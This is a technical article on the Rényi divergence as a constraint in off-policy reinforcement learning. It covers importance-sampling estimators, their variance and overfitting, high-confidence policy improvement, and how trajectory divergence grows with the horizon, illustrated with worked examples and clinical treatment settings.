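# Rényi divergence between trajectory distributions as a safety constraint in off-policy learning

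## Judging a new policy from data gathered by an old one

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. In off-policy learning, the agent learns about one way of acting from records of another. For example, a hospital may want to know how a new treatment rule would perform before any patient receives it, using only records of what its doctors did. Those records support a reliable answer only if the new rule stays close enough to the old practice. The Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, is one way to quantify this closeness. Researchers use it to limit how far a learning algorithm may move away from its data, so that they can claim, with a stated probability, that a new policy performs no worse than a known level.

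The setting is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s; a stochastic policy spreads its probability over several actions. A trajectory τ is one run of states and actions from the start to the horizon H, the step at which the run ends. Its return R(τ) is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

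Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, model intensive care for sepsis as a series of decisions made every four hours. The state summarizes the patient's measurements, the action is one of 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses, and the only reward comes at the end of the stay. The records contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors gave.

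A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action, and each move to the next state. The policy's expected return is the average of R(τ) under that distribution. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) calls the policy that generates the data the behaviour policy and the policy to learn about the target policy. Below, Q is the trajectory distribution under the behaviour policy, and P is the distribution under the target policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's expected return from trajectories drawn from Q, and off-policy learning also uses those trajectories to choose a better target policy.

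The obvious alternative is to run the new policy and measure its performance. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists applications where this could be costly or dangerous, including automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol, control of neural prostheses and online marketing.

### Reweighting old trajectories

Importance sampling, an old statistical technique that Precup and her co-authors applied to this problem, corrects for the mismatch between Q and P. The derivation multiplies and divides by Q(τ):

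E_P[R] = Σ P(τ) R(τ) = Σ Q(τ) · [P(τ)/Q(τ)] · R(τ)

= E_Q[w R], where w(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ).

The ratio w = P(τ)/Q(τ) is the importance weight. With N trajectories from Q, the importance sampling estimator is the average of weight times return, (1/N) Σ w_i R_i. Each term has mean E_P[R], so the estimator is unbiased for any N. The starting probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities appear in both P(τ) and Q(τ) and cancel. This leaves w as the product, over the steps of the trajectory, of the target policy's action probability divided by the behaviour policy's, so computing it doesn't require a model of the environment.

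The derivation's only condition is on support, and it requires Q(τ) to be positive wherever P(τ)R(τ) is not zero. If the target policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes, part of the sum is missing and more data cannot restore it. Thomas and his co-authors scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing part can only lower the estimate. With negative rewards, it can raise the estimate instead. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a sepsis policy that never treats critical patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so these patients' trajectories get weights near zero. Most of the deaths, and with them most of the negative rewards, drop out of the estimate, so a terrible policy scores very well.

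A common variant, Σ w_i R_i / Σ w_i, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Precup and her co-authors call this self-normalised estimator weighted importance sampling. It is a weighted average of observed returns, so it always lies within their range. It is biased, but the bias vanishes as N grows.

### Ten samples by hand

Suppose a policy makes a single choice between two actions, A and B. The behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the target policy reverses these probabilities. A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The target policy's true expected return is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, above the behaviour policy's 0.53.

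Each sample of A has weight 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and each sample of B has weight 0.9/0.1 = 9. A typical batch of ten contains nine As and one B. The nine As then have a combined weight of 1 and the single B has a weight of 9, so nine tenths of the estimate depends on what happened that one time. The commonest batches look like this:

| Samples of B among the ten | Chance of such a batch | Importance sampling | Self-normalised |
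|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| One, paying 0 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One, paying 1 | 31% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two, both paying 1 | 12% | 1.84 | 0.98 |

None of these is close to 0.77. The importance sampling estimate is correct on average only because some batches give estimates that are far too low and others give estimates that are far too high, including some above 1, the maximum reward for any action. Its standard deviation is 0.77, as large as the value being estimated. Ten samples taken directly from the target policy would give a standard deviation of 0.12.

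Part of the problem is that B rarely appears exactly as often as expected. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, proposed replacing the behaviour policy's true probabilities with the frequencies in the data. In the last row of the table, B appeared in two of ten samples, so its weight falls from 9 to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the estimate falls from 1.84 to 0.95. The substitution often lowered the mean squared error across several simulated tasks, but it does not help with batches that contain no B.

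Longer trajectories make the weights more extreme because the ratios multiply. Thomas and his co-authors collected 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps from a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest in the sample was about 316, while the largest possible value was about 10^9.4. A ratio of just under 3 at each of the 20 steps would produce a value that large.

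Medical records raise the same difficulty. Pei and colleagues warn that when ratios are multiplied over a patient's stay, the weight can become concentrated on a few trajectories, and they give the resulting variance as one reason for not training their language model directly on patient outcomes. A common measure of the problem is the effective sample size, roughly the number of direct samples from the target policy that the weighted data are worth. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found an effective sample size of 0.21% among 44,894 stroke patients, or about 94 people, and ruled out importance sampling for that reason. Rhee's problem had only two decision steps, so this can happen even over a short horizon. The problem is especially severe when the target policy is deterministic because, as *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*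 (2018) points out, a patient history gets a weight of zero unless the doctors' every action matched the policy's choice.

Self-normalising reduces the variance, but it is not the best available correction. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) proved that in large samples it behaves like subtracting a fixed baseline, the target policy's true value, from every reward before weighting and adding it back afterwards. The baseline that minimises the variance is generally a different number, so an estimator that uses it does at least as well in large samples. In the example above, the best baseline is 0.80 and the true value is 0.77, and the two perform almost equally; either cuts the large-sample variance by a factor of about 4.5. Jeunen and Gupta expect the best baseline to bring larger gains when the policies differ a lot,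 but still regard self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small samples.

### Why maximising the estimate fails

Evaluation estimates the value of one fixed target policy, whereas learning searches over many target policies for the one with the highest estimate. This search favors policies whose value the estimator overestimates.

Suppose the optimiser in the two-action example can choose any probability p of playing B. The importance sampling estimate is linear in p, so it is always maximised by playing all A or all B. The optimiser chooses all B if at least one sample of B paid off, and all A otherwise. B is the better action, but 43% of batches of ten contain no successful B, and in those the optimiser chooses A. In another 19% of batches, B paid off at least twice, and the optimised estimate is 2 or higher, even though no policy can earn more than 1.

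There are far more ways to go wrong with trajectories than with single actions. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, observe that an optimiser with enough freedom puts as much probability as it can on the best sample in the batch. The resulting policy reproduces one lucky run, and the estimate is least trustworthy for this kind of policy because nearly all the weight is on that run.

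Swaminathan and Joachims showed in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015) that an importance-weighted estimate can overstate a policy's reward without limit. Their example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs. The reward is 2 when the output matches the input and 1 otherwise, and the behaviour policy picks outputs uniformly at random. If every input in the log is different, a policy that repeats the logged outputs gets a weight of k on every sample, so its estimated reward is at least k. With a thousand outputs, the estimate is at least 1,000, while the best possible policy has a true reward of 2.

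Shifting the rewards does not fix the problem. If we subtract 2 from each reward, so that a match earns 0 and a miss earns −1, the optimiser makes the opposite error. It picks outputs that never appear in the log, which gives every sample a weight of zero and produces a perfect estimated score of 0. Swaminathan and Joachims call both failures propensity overfitting, because the optimiser improves its score by changing the sum of the weights rather than by earning better rewards. Checking the average weight can reveal this, since it should be 1 for any fixed policy that satisfies the support condition.

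Their remedy is the self-normalised estimator, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards. Adding a constant to every reward also doesn't change which policy it scores highest. It consistently beat the conventional estimator in their experiments, but it seems to be only a partial remedy. In the two-action example, the optimiser still chooses the action with the higher sample average, however few samples that average is based on. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes a further problem when actions are continuous and the behaviour policy covers only a bounded range. An optimiser can then raise the self-normalised estimate by moving probability to the edge of that range or beyond it, away from the data, because this shrinks the denominator. Metelli and his co-authors judge that maximising either estimator directly fails in most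 cases. They instead maximise a lower bound that falls as the target policy moves away from the behaviour policy.

### What "safe" means here

This literature also usually defines safety in terms of a lower bound of this kind. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user picks a performance level and a small probability δ, and an algorithm is safe if the probability that it returns a policy with an expected return below that level is at most δ. The level is often the behaviour policy's return. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024), for instance, calls a learned policy safe if it performs at least as well as the policy that generated the dataset.

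The definition applies to the whole procedure, including the search. If an algorithm tests two candidate policies on the same data, each with error probability δ, the chance of wrongly passing at least one can reach 2δ, and a realistic search covers far more than two. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* therefore uses a fifth of the trajectories to find one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy. The guarantee also assumes that the environment will keep behaving as it did during data collection.

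Safety in this sense is narrower than in everyday use, because the guarantee covers only the average return. A policy that earns a return of 1 on 95% of trajectories and ends in disaster, with a return of 0, on the other 5% has an expected return of 0.95, so it meets a required level of 0.9. Keeping an agent out of dangerous states, or holding a separate cost below a limit, requires additional constraints.

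A confidence bound on a policy's expected reward cannot correct for a reward that measures the wrong thing. In a stroke study, Rhee first found an apparent improvement over doctors of 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), using an evaluation method that does not rely on importance weights. The reward partly measured how ill patients were on arrival, and once Rhee removed that component, the improvement shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

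Within those limits, this kind of safety means missing some improvements. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested the approach on mountain car, accepting the candidate with the highest lower bound and keeping the current policy if no bound beat it. Most of the candidates were good, but importance sampling produced much less improvement than the paper's own estimator, which adds a learned model of the returns. The main reason was that importance sampling could not accept a target policy that differed too much from the behaviour policy. How far can a target policy move from the behaviour policy before the old trajectories no longer support a reliable estimate of its return?

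## What the Rényi divergence measures

The Rényi divergence measures how far a target policy is from the policy that collected the data. It summarizes the spread of the importance weights in a single number. Every weight is 1 when the two policies are identical, and the weights spread out around an average of 1 as the policies move apart. The divergence is defined for any two probability distributions, so x in this section can be an action, a trajectory or any other random outcome.

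### The definition

The Rényi divergence of order α, for any positive α other than 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α−1) · ln E_Q[w^α], where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

Raising the weights to a higher power makes the largest ones count for more, so α sets how strongly rare, heavily weighted samples influence the result. The exponentiated Rényi divergence, d_α(P‖Q) = exp(D_α(P‖Q)), undoes the logarithm.

The family dates from 1961. Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, asked which formulas could measure the information gained when one distribution replaces another. He required, among other things, that information from independent sources add up, and that the total be some kind of average over the individual outcomes, each of which contributes log w(x). He proved that this leaves two possibilities. With an ordinary average, the result is E_P[ln w], the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is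 the most widely used measure of this kind. With an exponential average, which gives large contributions extra influence when α is above 1, it is the Rényi divergence. (Rényi used logarithms to base 2, which changes the units of D_α but not the value of d_α, provided the exponential also has base 2.)

The KL divergence is the limit of D_α as α approaches 1. At α = 1 the formula gives 0/0, because the average weight under Q is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The limit is the slope of ln E_Q[w^α] at α = 1, which is E_Q[w ln w] = E_P[ln w]. As α tends to infinity, the largest weight dominates the average, and D_α approaches the logarithm of that weight.

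In the two-action example from the previous section, the weights are one ninth with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. The divergences are:

| Order α | D_α | d_α |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.02 | 2.78 |
| 1 (KL) | 1.76 | 5.80 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 8.11 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 8.54 |
| ∞ | 2.20 | 9 |

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), a reference work on both measures, includes a special case that makes such numbers easier to interpret. If P is Q restricted to some event A, every sample inside A has weight 1/Q(A), every other sample has weight 0, and D_α equals −ln Q(A) for every order. If Q(A) is 1/8, d_α is 8, and one in eight samples from Q is as good as a sample from P. The value of 8.11 in the table has a similar meaning, since ten samples from the behaviour policy are little more useful than one from the target policy.

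When P can produce outcomes that Q never does, D_α is infinite by convention for α above 1. Van Erven and Harremoës illustrate how the formula can go wrong in this case with P = (1/2, 1/2) and Q = (1, 0). The second outcome never appears in samples from Q, and the first always has weight 1/2, so averaging w² over the samples gives 1/4. The resulting estimate of D_2 is log(1/4) ≈ −1.39, although a Rényi divergence cannot be negative and the true value is infinite. A check for missing outcomes therefore has to use the policies' probabilities rather than the sampled weights.

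### The link to the importance weights

Multiplying the definition by α−1 and exponentiating gives all the moments of the weights:

E_Q[w^α] = d_α(P‖Q)^(α−1).

For α = 2 the exponent is 1, so the mean of w² is simply d_2. Since the mean of w is 1, the variance follows immediately:

Var_Q[w] = E_Q[w²] − (E_Q[w])² = d_2(P‖Q) − 1.

This is why order 2 has a special role in off-policy learning. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) made the connection for supervised learning, where training and test examples may follow different distributions. It showed that importance weighting can come with guarantees even when the weights have no upper limit, as long as d_2 is finite. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) used the same family of divergences for learning from several data sources.

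The variance of the weights is also the χ² divergence, defined as the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) over all x. Substituting P = wQ turns this sum into the mean of (w − 1)² under Q, which is the variance of w. Therefore χ² = d_2 − 1 and D_2 = ln(1 + χ²). In the two-action example, χ² is 7.11.

The 2018 conference paper by Metelli and colleagues misprints the moment identity as E_Q[w^α] = d_α, omitting the exponent α − 1 on d_α. The journal version, *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020), prints it correctly. The error makes no difference at order 2, where the exponent is 1, but it would be serious at order 3. In the two-action example, the mean of w³ is 72.9, while d_3 is 8.54.

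### Basic properties

The Rényi divergence is never negative. For α above 1, the function w^α is convex, so its average is at least the average weight raised to the power α. The average weight is 1, so the logarithm is at least 0. For α below 1, the inequality and the sign of α−1 both reverse, so the divergence is still at least 0. It is zero only when P and Q are identical. At order 2, the divergence is non-negative because the variance of the weights cannot be negative.

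**It grows with α.** Since Q(x)w(x)^α equals P(x)w(x)^(α−1), the average can also run over samples from P:

d_α(P‖Q) = (E_P[w^(α−1)])^(1/(α−1)).

The exponentiated Rényi divergence d_α is a power mean of the importance weights under P, so it never falls as the order α rises. Order 1 gives the geometric mean, order 2 the ordinary mean, and order ∞ the maximum. d_2 is therefore the average weight of trajectories sampled from the target policy.

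The KL divergence is never larger than D_2, so a limit on D_2 limits both. Pinsker's inequality for the KL divergence then implies that no event's probability can differ between P and Q by more than √(D_2/2). If D_2 is 0.02, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. A limit on the KL divergence does not limit D_2, which can be infinite even when the KL divergence is small. In an example from Van Erven and Harremoës, P has density e^(−2|x|) and Q is a standard normal distribution. The KL divergence is about 0.17, but D_α is infinite for every α above 1.

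**The Rényi divergence is not symmetric**, so exchanging P and Q generally changes its value, except at order 1/2. Suppose the behaviour policy picks A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the target policy picks them equally often. Then d_2 is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78. With the roles exchanged, it is only 0.81/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 1.64, because the data now contain plenty of both actions instead of few samples of B. In off-policy learning, the target policy always comes first and the behaviour policy second.

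**It adds up over independent parts.** If x consists of two independent parts under both P and Q, its weight is the product of the two parts' weights. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the logarithms add:

D_α(P₁ × P₂ ‖ Q₁ × Q₂) = D_α(P₁‖Q₁) + D_α(P₂‖Q₂).

The exponentiated divergences multiply instead, so making the two-action choice twice, independently, raises d_2 from 8.11 to about 66. The steps of a trajectory are usually not independent, because each state depends on earlier actions, so trajectories need a more careful calculation.

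**Processing the data cannot increase the Rényi divergence.** Suppose we merge some outcomes into one category. The category's weight is then the average, under Q, of its outcomes' weights. Averaging removes the variation within each category, so the mean of w² cannot rise. A similar argument works for the other orders.

For example, suppose the behaviour policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the target policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The weights are 1/9, 16 and 2, and d_2 is 13.0. If we record only whether the agent chose the first action, the other two merge into one category with weight 9, and d_2 falls to 8.11. Similarly, a trajectory determines its return, so the divergence between the two policies' distributions of returns cannot exceed the divergence between their distributions of trajectories. It may be much smaller, since different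 trajectories can have the same return.

Adding a random step with the same conditional probabilities under both distributions, such as the environment's transition to the next state, does not change the Rényi divergence, because those probabilities cancel in the importance weight.

**Mixing target policies preserves the limit on D_α.** If two target policies both satisfy the limit, so does a policy that randomly picks one of them to follow before each run, because the set of distributions within a given divergence of Q is convex. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this convexity for all orders, even though D_α is not a convex function of P when α is above 1.

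### Normal distributions

When actions are continuous, as with the forces that a robot's motors apply, a policy often draws them from a normal distribution. The divergence then has a closed form. For P = N(μ_P, σ_P²) and Q = N(μ_Q, σ_Q²),

D_α(P‖Q) = α(μ_P − μ_Q)² / (2σ_α²) + 1/(1−α) · ln[σ_α / (σ_P^(1−α) σ_Q^α)],

where σ_α² = ασ_Q² + (1−α)σ_P². The formula holds when σ_α² is positive.

The simplest case compares N(m, 1) with N(0, 1). Dividing the densities gives w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), so w² = exp(2mx − m²). For a standard normal x, the mean of exp(tx) is exp(t²/2). With t = 2m, this gives

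d_2 = exp(2m² − m²) = exp(m²), and so D_2 = m².

The exponential makes even moderate shifts expensive:

| Shift m, in standard deviations | d_2 | What 1,000 samples are worth (1,000/d_2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 779 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 368 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 18 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.1 |

Because D_2 grows with the square of the shift, a policy's divergence from the original after several small updates can exceed the sum of the divergences of the individual updates. If a policy shifts by 1 twice in the same direction, each new policy has a divergence of 1 from the one before it, but the final policy has a divergence of 4 from the original.

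The closed form is also more reliable than estimating d_2 from sampled weights. At m = 3, nearly all of the mean of w² comes from values of x near 6, but only about one in a billion draws from Q exceeds 6, so an average of w² over a few thousand samples would almost always be far too low.

A change in the width of the distribution can do worse damage. At order 2, the mean of w² is the integral of P²/Q. When both means are zero, the integrand is proportional to

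exp[−x² (1/σ_P² − 1/(2σ_Q²))].

The integral is finite only if the expression in round brackets is positive, which requires

σ_P² < 2σ_Q².

For Gaussian policies, d_2 is finite only if the target's standard deviation is less than √2 (about 1.41) times the behaviour policy's. The means don't affect this condition, because the x² terms dominate far from the center. With equal means and σ_Q = 1, d_2 is 1.11 at σ_P = 1.2, 3.57 at σ_P = 1.4, and infinite at σ_P = 1.5. Narrowing the target distribution raises d_2 more gradually, to 1.51 at σ_P = 0.5 and 7.09 at σ_P = 0.1.

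Both papers by Metelli and colleagues print the condition as σ_P < 2σ_Q, apparently omitting the squares. This contradicts their own closed form, which requires 2σ_Q² − σ_P² to be positive. Cortes and colleagues correctly give σ_Q > (√2/2)σ_P. A program that used the misprinted condition would accept a target policy whose standard deviation is 1.5 times the behaviour policy's, for which the weights have infinite variance.

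With several action dimensions, the error can go unnoticed. The multivariate formula is

D_α(P‖Q) = (α/2) Δᵀ Σ_α⁻¹ Δ − 1/(2(α−1)) · ln[det Σ_α / (det(Σ_P)^(1−α) det(Σ_Q)^α)],

where Δ is the difference between the means and Σ_α = αΣ_Q + (1−α)Σ_P. This matrix must be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. If the target is 1.5 times too wide in each of two dimensions, both eigenvalues of Σ_2 are negative, but their product, the determinant, is positive. With equal means, the formula then returns a d_2 of 1.78, which looks harmless, although the true value is infinite.

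Cortes and colleagues showed how the condition affects learning. They trained a classifier on points from one mixture of two normal distributions and tested it on another, using importance weights to correct for the mismatch. When the training distribution's standard deviation was 0.75 times the test distribution's, just above the threshold of 0.71, the classifier learned fairly quickly, even though the weights had no upper limit. At a ratio of 0.3, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. These results fit the theory, but two ratios are too few to locate the threshold.

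The condition for a finite divergence becomes stricter as the order increases. σ_α² must be positive, so σ_P² must be less than ασ_Q²/(α−1). This limit is 1.5σ_Q² at order 3 and approaches σ_Q² as α grows. Metelli and colleagues therefore regard a finite d_2 as a reasonable compromise. Requiring an upper limit on the weights would prevent a policy from becoming wider than the one that gathered the data, and an agent may need a wider policy to explore.

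### Small changes to a policy

A learning algorithm usually changes a policy by adjusting a vector of parameters ω, such as the weights of a neural network. For a small change Δ, all the Rényi divergences have the same simple form:

D_α(p_{ω+Δ} ‖ p_ω) ≈ (α/2) Δᵀ F Δ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average under p_ω of s(x)s(x)ᵀ, where s(x) is the gradient of ln p_ω(x) with respect to the parameters. F measures how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. A small change to an influential parameter can therefore produce a larger divergence than a large change to one that hardly affects the agent's behaviour.

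To see where the formula comes from, write the weight as w = 1 + u. For a small change, u is approximately Δᵀs(x), so the mean of u² is about ΔᵀFΔ. The mean of u is exactly 0, because the mean weight is 1. Expanding (1 + u)^α to second order then gives

E_Q[w^α] ≈ 1 + (α(α−1)/2) ΔᵀFΔ.

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α−1 gives the result. When α = 2, the variance of the weights is approximately ΔᵀFΔ, which connects the divergence to natural gradient methods. To the same approximation, D_2 is twice the KL divergence, so for small enough steps, limiting one has about the same effect as limiting the other.

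For the two-action policy, if the parameter is the probability q of choosing B, then F = 1/(q(1−q)) and the variance formula is exact. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a variance of 0.8²/0.09 = 7.11, the same value as before. F is 11.1 at q = 0.1 and 4 at q = 0.5, so a given change in probability produces nearly three times as much variance when B was rare in the data as when both actions were equally likely.

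The expansion needs a sufficiently smooth family of distributions, and van Erven and Harremoës knew of no reference that stated the exact conditions. Even for normal distributions, the expansion can be badly wrong when the change is not small. If a policy's standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, the expansion gives a D_2 of 0.020, close to the true 0.023. For a rise to 1.4, it gives 0.32 instead of 1.27, and for a rise to 1.5, it gives 0.5 although the true divergence is infinite.

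## The divergence between trajectory distributions

An agent can compute the divergence between its policies' action distributions in any given state from the policies themselves. Bounding the target policy's return requires the divergence between distributions over whole trajectories. The trajectory divergence also depends on how the environment responds to actions, which is usually unknown to the agent, and it can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

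### What cancels and what remains

Let π_P be the target policy, π_Q the behaviour policy, ρ(s) the probability of starting in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The target policy produces a trajectory τ = (s_0, a_0, …, s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) with probability

P(τ) = ρ(s_0) · Π_t π_P(a_t|s_t) T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t),

where the product runs over the steps t = 0, …, H−1. Q(τ) is the same expression with π_Q in place of π_P. In the importance weight, as we saw earlier, ρ and T cancel:

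w(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ) = Π_t π_P(a_t|s_t)/π_Q(a_t|s_t).

This cancellation happens separately for each trajectory, but d_2 is an average over all of them. The average counts each trajectory in proportion to Q(τ), which contains ρ and T:

d_2(P‖Q) = Σ_τ Q(τ) w(τ)² = Σ_τ ρ(s_0) · Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) · π_P(a_t|s_t)²/π_Q(a_t|s_t).

One factor of π_Q cancels at each step, but the transition probabilities remain. Metelli and colleagues point out that an algorithm without a model of a stochastic environment therefore cannot compute d_2 exactly, even if both policies are Gaussian.

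The environment can make a large difference. Take the two-action example from the previous sections, in which the behaviour policy picks B with probability 0.1 and the target policy with probability 0.9, and add a second choice. The first action determines where the agent makes it. In state X, the policies disagree as much as they did at the start, so the divergence there is 8.11. In state Y, they are identical, so it is 1. If B leads to X and A leads to Y, then

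d_2 = (0.9²/0.1) × 8.11 + (0.1²/0.9) × 1 = 65.7.

If B leads to Y and A leads to X, then

d_2 = (0.9²/0.1) × 1 + (0.1²/0.9) × 8.11 = 8.19.

The two policies are the same in both cases, and only the transitions differ.

### An exact identity

The trajectory divergence can still be written in terms of the divergences in individual states. For a state s, let

d_2(s) = Σ_a π_P(a|s)²/π_Q(a|s)

be the exponentiated divergence between the two action distributions. Dividing each term of this sum by the total gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1, and so defines a third policy:

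π_M(a|s) = π_P(a|s)² / (π_Q(a|s) d_2(s)).

We can call this the tilted policy. It differs from the behaviour policy in the same direction as the target policy does, but by more. In the two-action example, it picks B with probability 0.9986. If the behaviour policy draws actions from N(0, 1) and the target policy from N(m, 1), the tilted policy draws them from N(2m, 1), whose mean is twice as far from 0 as the target policy's.

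By definition, π_P²/π_Q equals d_2(s) π_M. Substituting this at every step of the sum for d_2(P‖Q) gives

d_2(P‖Q) = Σ_τ [ρ(s_0) · Π_t π_M(a_t|s_t) T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)] · Π_t d_2(s_t).

The expression in square brackets is the probability of the trajectory under the tilted policy. Therefore

**d_2(P‖Q) = E_M[Π_t d_2(s_t)]**,

where E_M is the average over trajectories of the tilted policy. The identity is exact for any environment, as long as d_2(s) is finite in the states that the target policy can reach. In the example where B leads to X, the starting state contributes 8.11, and the next state contributes 8.11 with probability 0.9986 and 1 otherwise. The result is 65.7, as before.

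The divergence depends on how much the policies disagree in the states that the tilted policy visits. The behaviour policy may rarely visit those states, which makes the divergence hard to estimate from its data.

The same argument works for other orders, with a tilted policy proportional to π_P^α π_Q^(1−α). This construction also appears in information theory, where *The Augustin Capacity and Center* (2018) calls it the tilted channel. A channel assigns a distribution of outputs to each input, much as a policy assigns a distribution of actions to each state. At order 1 the tilted policy is the target policy, and the KL divergence between trajectories is the sum of the per-step KL divergences, averaged over the target policy's trajectories. This rule does not carry over to order 2. *The Augustin Capacity and Center* notes that the Rényi divergence averaged over inputs agrees with the divergence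 between the joint distributions at order 1, but not at other orders.

If the transition probabilities are known, the identity also gives a way to compute d_2 without listing every trajectory. Set V_H(s) = 1 for all states and work backwards:

V_t(s) = Σ_a [π_P(a|s)²/π_Q(a|s)] · Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a) V_{t+1}(s′).

The average of V_0 over the starting states is d_2(P‖Q). Computing it this way is practical for small simulated problems, where the result can be used to check the estimators below.

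### The power-of-H bound

Let d_max be the largest value of d_2(s) in any state. Each of the H factors in the identity is at most d_max, so their product is at most d_max^H, and so is its average:

d_2(P‖Q) ≤ (d_max)^H.

Metelli and colleagues state this bound for every order and prove it by induction on the horizon. The identity also gives a lower bound, the smallest per-state value raised to the power H. Because every d_2(s) is at least 1, lengthening a trajectory never reduces its divergence. Per-decision importance sampling makes use of this by weighting each reward only by the action ratios up to its own time step.

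The upper bound is exact when d_2(s) equals d_max in every state where the target policy may have to choose an action. The tilted policy can reach the same states as the target policy because it gives positive probability to the same actions. In the example, the bound is 8.11², or 65.8, whether B leads to X or Y. This is nearly exact when B leads to X, where the true value is 65.7, but the true value is 8.19 when B leads to Y.

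The bound can be much looser over a long horizon. If two policies make the two-action choice differently at the first of 100 steps and then behave identically, d_2 is 8.11, but the bound is 8.11^100, or about 10^91. In their 2018 conference paper, Metelli and colleagues call the bound "extremely conservative" and add that it is hard to compute because it requires searching all states for the largest divergence. That search includes states the agent may never visit.

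When two policies differ by a similar amount in every state, d_2 grows exponentially, so the exponential growth is not only an artefact of a loose bound.

### Growth with the horizon

The simplest case is a pair of Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation, whose means differ by m standard deviations in every state. The previous section showed that d_2(s) is then exp(m²). This value is the same everywhere, so the power-of-H bound is exact and

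d_2(P‖Q) = exp(Hm²),

whatever the environment does. Over 100 steps, the results are:

| Shift at each step, in standard deviations | d_2 for one step | d_2 for 100 steps | What 1,000 trajectories are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 55 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 7 × 10^10 | 0.00000001 |

The last column is the effective sample size, 1,000/d_2. A shift of half a standard deviation would be hard to notice in any single action, since the two distributions overlap by about 80%. But over 100 steps, it would take about 70 billion trajectories from the behaviour policy to match one from the target policy.

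A shift of m at each of H steps produces the same divergence as a single shift of m√H. For a fixed divergence, the shift allowed at each step is therefore proportional to 1/√H. To keep d_2 at 2.7, the shift per step can be 0.1 over 100 steps but only 0.045 over 500 steps, the horizon in the experiments of Metelli and colleagues. Extra action dimensions have the same effect as extra steps. If a robot has six motors and the target policy shifts each one by 0.1, d_2 over 100 steps is exp(6), or about 400.

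Changes in width also compound. A target policy whose standard deviation is 1.2 times the behaviour policy's has a d_2 of 1.11 over one step, but about 47,000 over 100 steps.

Discrete actions can be just as demanding. If the target policy is deterministic, d_2(s) is 1 divided by the probability that the behaviour policy takes the same action. If a treatment rule agrees with a doctor's choice with probability 0.9 at each of 20 decisions, d_2 is 1/0.9^20, or about 8, and the records of 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 120. If the probability is only 0.7, d_2 is about 1,250 and the effective sample size is less than one.

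Theoretical work often hides this growth inside a constant. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti et al., 2026) proves that an algorithm can learn faster by reusing old trajectories. It makes an assumption standard in the area, that d_2 between the trajectory distributions of any two policies under consideration is at most some constant D. The error bound for its gradient estimate grows with √D. For the Gaussian policies in the table, allowing shifts of up to 0.5 would make D at least 7 × 10^10 over 100 steps, which multiplies the error bound by about 270,000.

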